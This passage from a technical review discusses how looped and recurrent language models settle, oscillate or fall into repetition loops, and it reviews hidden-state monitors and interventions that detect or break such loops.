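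Kim then strengthened the evidence against a decision that a network was already holding, and tracked the fixed point that stored the decision. In some networks, this stable fixed point disappeared in a fold, which is the saddle-node bifurcation of the small GRUs in reverse. The fixed point and a saddle merge and vanish, and a real eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches 1 as they meet. In other networks, the fixed point lost its stability through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of the Andronov–Hopf bifurcation in the two-unit GRU. A complex pair of eigenvalues reaches absolute value 1, and the fixed point remains but starts to repel nearby states, which then circle around it.

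The outcome depended mostly on the random initial weights. Among ten networks that were trained on the same task from different starts and could not be told apart by accuracy, five had a fold, one had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one kept its fixed point throughout the tested range, and three had no second stable state to lose.

Close to a fold, the motion in the critical direction follows

u_{t+1} = u_t + gε + bu_t²

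Here ε is how far the evidence exceeds the strength at which the fixed point vanishes, and g and b are constants that Kim computed from the trained weights. The map h → h + h² + 0.0001, which has the ghost of a fixed point at 0, is of this form. Treating the steps as continuous and starting at u = 0, the state needs about

τ = π / (2√(gbε))

passes to escape. With g = b = 1, this is 16 passes for ε = 0.01 and 157 for ε = 0.0001, so a problem 100 times closer to the fold takes ten times as long.

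The formula also predicts the share of problems left unsolved after a given number of passes. A problem needs more than N passes if ε is below a threshold proportional to 1/N². If problems are spread evenly near the fold, the share still unsolved after N passes is also proportional to 1/N², so doubling N cuts it to a quarter. A problem that is unsolved after N passes needs another N on average. Kim tested this on 84,000 problems in seven networks. Where the formula predicted that 1% would remain unsolved, the measured share was between 0.7% and 1.1%.

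The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation has no such law. In the network that Kim followed in detail, the fixed point became unstable at h = 0.0386, and the state began to circle once every 42 passes. It kept circling until h reached 0.0497, above which it escaped to the other decision. Between these two values, the network did not reach a decision within 250,000 passes.

| | Fold | Neimark–Sacker bifurcation |
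|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | A real one reaches 1 | A complex pair reaches length 1 |
| Fixed point | Merges with a saddle and vanishes | Remains but becomes unstable |
| Motion just beyond it | A slow passage, then escape | Bounded circling |
| Effect of more passes | Solves more problems at a predictable rate | May not help at all |

These networks had states with only 16 to 20 dimensions and made a single decision, so the result does not apply directly to language models. It does show that the spectral radius of A is an incomplete test, because the full Jacobian reached or crossed the limit of 1 in many of the networks even though Kim fixed the carry-over at 0.90 in all of them. He proposes recording how many passes a large looped model needs on each problem and checking for the 1/N² law.

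### Tokens that settle at different depths

If easy tokens settle sooner than hard ones, a model can save time by stopping early on them. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn's inner loop once the predicted probabilities barely changed from one pass to the next (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.0005). Moral scenarios took 3.5 more passes on average than questions about high-school mathematics. Training used the same number of passes for every token in a text, so this difference arose without any incentive to stop early. Stopping early lowered the model's score on a conversation test only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

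Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured when individual tokens settled in Huginn. They counted a token as settled from the first pass after which its state never again changed by 2% or more per pass. Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, even though each token can attend to all those before it and might therefore be expected to settle after them. The correlation between position and settling depth was only 0.14.

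A settled state also saves memory. A looped transformer ordinarily stores separate keys and values for every pass, but if they no longer change, the last set can replace the earlier ones. In models with five passes, this cut the memory for keys and values to a third. Models trained with varying numbers of passes lost little accuracy, but a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had always trained with exactly five passes solved only 21.2% of GSM8K problems with the reduced memory, compared with 50.6% with the full memory.

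Fixed points save work in training as well. Let J be the Jacobian of one pass at the fixed point, and B the derivative of that pass with respect to the weights. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to the weights is then

(I − J)⁻¹B = B + JB + J²B + …

The sum converges if the spectral radius of J is below 1. A program can calculate the first few terms from the final state alone, without going back through all the passes. Huang and colleagues used this truncated sum in reinforcement learning and halved the time for scoring answers and computing gradients. Four terms leave an error of 6% along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, but 92% along one with an eigenvalue of 0.98, so the approximation is poor when the state settles slowly along some direction.

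These savings have a drawback, because training with varying numbers of passes devotes less effort to the number that users will choose. Huang and colleagues therefore let the model learn how to distribute its training over different depths. With the reduced memory, their 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 47.9% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than the fixed-depth model with its full memory, though the two were about equal on average over other benchmarks. Each result comes from a single training run. Huang and colleagues describe the value of fixed points as contested, since some developers prefer a small, fixed number of passes and don't try to reach a fixed point.

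### Does oscillation help or only cause delay?

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied oscillation in looped networks that solve puzzles, including the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Near a solution, the slowest part of the motion often oscillated. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, it flipped from one side of the solution to the other at almost every step. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it spiralled inward, turning about 4 degrees per step.

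One slow oscillation can delay the whole state. Suppose that u is the oscillating part and v is the rest, and that

u_{t+1} = −0.98u_t

v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + u_t

By itself, v would shrink to a thousandth of its size in ten steps, but it takes about 340 because u keeps pushing it. Park and Rusch prove that the rest of the state generally shrinks at the slower rate. To confirm this, they removed the oscillating part once, near a solution, and then let the networks continue as usual. The networks settled sooner, by about as many steps as predicted from the Jacobian. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, the removal reduced the median settling time from 218 layer evaluations to 162.

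This suggests that developers should damp oscillations, but the effect depends on when the damping starts. In another experiment on the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update from a chosen step onward.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Damping the oscillation before the answer is stable | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
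| Equally strong damping of another direction before the answer is stable | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Damping the oscillation after the answer is stable | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The simplest interpretation is that the motion contributes to the solution early and only causes delay later. The evidence for the early contribution is moderate, because the first two confidence intervals overlap. The late result is less surprising, because the experiment selected a period in which the answer no longer changed. Neither result shows what the oscillation computes.

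In Park and Rusch's Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, rotating a token's state vector has no effect on the answer, and the update preserves this symmetry. The model stops updating the state once it has stopped changing apart from such rotations. On hard sudokus, the median run stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, and 99.9% of the runs that stopped had the right answer, compared with 91.1%. About 2% of the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner's runs did not stop within the limit of 35,000 steps. On mazes with a single solution, it was slightly slower, with a median of 42 steps against 36. It also uses momentum in its updates, and removing the momentum lowered its accuracy on sudokus from 97.9% to 87.8%, so the symmetry does not explain the whole improvement.

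The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stopped at a fixed point on every sudoku but solved only 91.1% of them. Reaching a fixed point therefore does not indicate whether the problem is solved.

### What settling can cost

Requiring every pass to be a contraction would guarantee a unique fixed point for each text, but it would limit what the model can compute. If each pass at least halves the distance between any two states, ten passes reduce the state's distance from the fixed point to less than 0.1% of its initial value, and later passes can hardly change the answer. Such a loop could not solve a problem that takes hundreds of steps, each building on the last. The model needs directions in which information survives for many passes, and the state settles slowly along those directions.

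Labovich therefore requires only local attraction, where the state must converge once it is close to the fixed point. Further away, it can take a long path that includes circling or drift. This fits Park and Rusch's experiments, in which damping did harm only before the answer was stable. It also fits the finding that lasting circling is rare in Huginn, since a state can circle for a while and still settle before the 128th pass. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. Their experiment with ρ measured perplexity, which hardly tests long chains of dependent steps.

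In text generation, stopping the iteration early also leaves a small error in the state. Like a rounding error, it can change which token is chosen when the two highest logits are close. A stopping rule could allow for this by requiring more passes in those cases.

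## Predicting a loop from the hidden state

A program that reads only the output can't detect a loop until some text has repeated. The hidden state might give an earlier warning, because it changes before each new token appears. Most studies of such signals used transformers and recorded the activations of single tokens or sentences, which are only part of the state.

### A region linked to repetition

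In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a region of activation space that models occupy while repeating themselves. They studied 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 1,368 repetitive answers with 1,368 ordinary ones. They used a classifier to pick the 20 to 61 feed-forward units whose activity best separated the two groups, then reduced these to fewer directions with principal component analysis. The repetition region is the part of this reduced space where states from repetitive answers are denser than states from ordinary ones.

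The classifiers correctly classified 96.6% to 98.8% of the held-out answers. Most of the repetitive examples came from passages that were already repeating, so this accuracy measures how well the classifiers recognise repetition rather than how well they predict it. The two groups of answers also came from different prompts, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the prompts apart.

Wang and colleagues fed the models finished texts and plotted the path of the activations in nine examples. In several of them, the activations began to move towards the repetition region during the first occurrence of the unit that later repeated. Later repetitions cannot explain this, since they do not affect activations at earlier positions. Wang and colleagues date the start of a loop to the second occurrence, so the movement precedes the loop by at most the length of the repeated unit.

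They caution that there is no single route into repetition. Some paths went straight into the region, while others curved or turned back on the way. Anyone building a monitor would also need to know how often ordinary text moves towards the region without ever repeating, which examples that all end in repetition cannot show.

### The effective rank of a run

A loop might also show up as a run that reaches fewer new states. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, measured this in text-to-speech models, which generate audio tokens much as a language model generates words. They gave six models sentences such as "The dog was very … big", with up to 32 copies of "very". Control sentences of the same length used varied words instead of the copies. With six or more copies, the models spoke exactly the right number in 18.2% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the controls.

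To measure the variety of hidden states in a run, they used the effective rank. Write the states as the rows of a matrix, compute its singular values and divide each by their sum. This gives shares p_i, and the effective rank is

N_eff = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Suppose a run of 100 steps alternates between two perpendicular states of length 1. The shares are both 0.5, so the effective rank is 2, and it would still be 2 after a million steps. If the run spends 90 steps in one state and 10 in the other, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.75. A run through 100 perpendicular states has an effective rank of 100. The measure counts directions rather than states, so a cycle of seven states evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero also has an effective rank of 2.

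In the speech models, the effective rank grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, but at a median of 0.46 times the rate for the controls. In Llasa-1B, for example, the rate was 18.2, compared with 56.7 for the controls. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the number of copies would add about 13 to the effective rank, compared with 39 for the controls. Further copies would have added nothing if the state had settled on a point or an exact cycle. The growth rate was clearly above zero in five of the six models, so repetition slowed the arrival of new states but did not stop it.

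Borodin and colleagues also tested whether repeated words bring the states closer together. They estimated the map from the state at the end of one copy to the state at the end of the next, and found that its largest singular value was between 21 and 348. This rules out a contraction in ordinary distance, but it does not imply that the states separate in the long run. They also tried to find the cause of the miscounting by transferring part of the state between runs, but the experiment failed its control test. It therefore remains unclear whether the miscounting comes from the state or from how the model reads it.

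In this experiment, repeating the word was correct, and the models stopped early or undercounted more often than they looped or overcounted. A monitor based on effective rank alone could therefore flag legitimate repetition as a loop.

### Warnings before the text repeats

Duan and colleagues tested early warning directly in eight reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences in loops from ordinary reasoning, using the average hidden vector of each sentence. During generation, the classifier gives sentence i a score x_i, and the monitor keeps a running total

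S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

where r is the average score in runs without loops. Four sentences that each score 0.5 above r raise the total from 0 to 2, and four that score 0.5 below r bring it back to 0. The monitor raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

It caught 64% to 76% of the loops made of whole sentences before exact repetition began, with an average warning of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, depending on the model. But it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of runs without loops. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to raise an alarm, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

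Loops are much rarer in ordinary use than in this balanced test, so most alarms would be false. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the monitor detected 76% of loops and had a false-alarm rate of 28%. On a set of graduate-level questions, 6.25% of this model's answers contained sentence loops. If the monitor had the same rates there, 1,000 answers would produce about 48 correct warnings and 263 false ones. The number of false alarms might be lower, because Duan and colleagues measured the rate on problems designed to provoke loops.

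The monitor may warn so early because it detects the first stage of a loop rather than a state that precedes it. When Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 clusters by their hidden vectors, the sentences were already cycling through the same clusters while their wording still varied. The researchers did not apply the monitor to loops of digits, because a correct calculation can also produce long runs of repeated digits.

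### Cutting the text and trying again

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) detects loops that have already begun. Its classifier takes the hidden vector at the blank line after each paragraph as input. When it flags two paragraphs in a row, the program cuts the text there and adds a prompt that gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish. With greedy decoding on a set of difficult science questions, this shortened the average output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 12,974 to 6,027 tokens and lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 42.4%.

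The case for cutting is weaker when the model samples its tokens. In greedy runs, 82% to 98% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were close copies of earlier ones, depending on the test. At a temperature of 0.6, the share was 14% to 77%, so many runs would have left the loop without being cut. On school maths problems at this temperature, cutting without a second attempt lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, because it stopped many runs that would have reached the right answer. A second attempt brought accuracy back to 89.7%, although some runs in these experiments fell into a loop again.

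Here the hidden state only triggers the intervention, which changes the text. Duan and colleagues similarly respond to a loop by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer.

### Does moving the state end the loop?

Activity that accompanies a loop need not sustain it. To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues changed the part of the activations that lies along the repetition directions:

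new activations = old activations + α × (part along the repetition directions)

The part is measured relative to an average state, so α = −1 removes the deviation from that average and α = −2 reverses it. Raising α from −2 to 2 made repetition more common in all 23 models, by 11.9 percentage points on average. The directions therefore influence repetition, but most of the repetition often remained even when the deviation was reversed. For example, the repetition rate in Mistral-7B-Instruct was 76% at α = −2 and 90% at α = 2.

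Pushing the hidden state out of the region that a classifier has learned to associate with loops does not guarantee that the model will continue with sensible text. In the one-number model with swapped tokens, for example, a small push leaves the state in the same basin, and a larger one only replaces an endless run of 1s with an endless run of 0s.

Similar failures occur in real models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports experiments on four Gemma 4 models that tend to loop when writing long factual lists. In the smallest model, Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the three neurons that seemed to promote looping most. This reduced loops from 13 to 4 in 128 runs, but the remaining four lists got stuck on a constellation's name, and the name differed between runs. With the best edits for each model, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs on new seeds and prompts. Random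 edits of the same size did about as well in some settings, including the 26-billion-parameter model, so the chosen components are not always specific to loops.

The strongest signal was also a poor guide to which layers to edit. In the smallest model, the signal was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the best edit changed layers 10 and 12. When the two largest models had more tokens available, their remaining failures shifted from exact repetition towards endless self-correction about facts they could not recall.

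### Tests on recurrent and hybrid models

The same researchers edited 100 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, whose family combines recurrent and attention layers. The edit stopped 56 loops but introduced 24 new ones, reducing the total from 74 to 42 in 400 runs. Measured with a second detector, it removed repetition from 111 runs, but 54 of those still continued to the length limit. Wang and colleagues also included a larger Qwen3.5 model in their tests. Both interventions changed feed-forward units, so neither tested whether changing the recurrent state itself would end a loop.

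Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, intervened in the recurrent blocks of Mamba and related models. They multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5, which improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The benchmarks test question answering, instruction following and retrieval from long texts, but not looping. *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models* describes a component that detects cycling in the state, but the component was meant to keep the model from ending too early.

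In a recurrent model, how long an intervention's effect lasts depends on what it changes. Changing a layer's output affects the next token directly, while a change to the stored state fades at the decay rate of the head that contains it. If the change to the state fades before it alters any token, a contracting model returns to the same loop.

### Legitimate repetition

An intervention that weakens repetition may also damage tables, refrains and code. The edits to the Gemma models caused no statistically detectable decline on general benchmarks, but these benchmarks hardly test long, regular output. On prompts with a fixed list of correct items, the smallest model's coverage fell from 80% to 70%, mainly because of longer lists such as the chemical elements. By comparison, a repetition penalty of 1.3 made 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust program run to the length limit with increasingly broken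 syntax. Wang and colleagues report that their interventions usually changed perplexity little, but a model with low perplexity can still omit a row of a table.

### Restoring an earlier state

*LoopGuard* comes close to this in transformers. It monitors the variety and compressibility of recent text and tracks how long the model has been almost certain of its next token. When these signals indicate a lasting loop, it removes the repeated passage from the cache but keeps the beginning of the text, a thin sample of the older context and some recent tokens. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the frequency of loops by more than 90 percentage points.

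A recurrent state mixes everything the model has read, so a program cannot simply delete one passage from it. The program can instead save copies of the state as the text grows and restore an earlier one. A layer state of 262,144 numbers takes about 0.5 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so a copy of 30 such layers would take about 16 megabytes, however long the text is. In a hybrid model, the program would also have to cut the attention cache back to the token at which the restored copy was saved.

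Under greedy decoding, restoring a copy of the complete state produces the same text and the same loop, so the program has to change something as well, for example by sampling with a new random seed or banning the token that led into the loop. The copy must also be old enough to be outside the loop's basin. If the reasoning starts repeating 1,500 tokens before the wording does, a copy from 200 tokens before the wording repeats may already be in the basin.

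### What a usable monitor would need

The false-alarm rate should be the share of whole answers that the monitor wrongly interrupts, because a long answer gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose each ordinary paragraph has an independent 5% chance of a false flag. Even if the monitor waits for two flags in a row, it will interrupt about a fifth of answers with 100 paragraphs. If the chance per paragraph is 1%, it will interrupt about 1% of those answers. The test set should contain ordinary requests in realistic proportions, along with plenty of code, tables and song lyrics.

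The monitor should also do better than a simple check of the output, which can recognise three repetitions of a ten-token sentence after 30 tokens. If the length limit is 30,000 tokens and the loop starts early, stopping then already avoids most of the waste, and a warning 1,500 tokens sooner saves little more. Early warning is more valuable if it leads to better answers, for instance because the model can still return to a line of reasoning that works.

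To test this in a recurrent model, one could save the complete state at each alarm and compare runs that continue unchanged, with resampling, from an older copy of the state, and after a random change to the state of the same size as the intended one. The main outcome should be the share of runs that finish with a correct answer, since removing repetition does not ensure that a run ends. Repeating the comparison after false alarms would measure how much the intervention harms runs that would not have looped.
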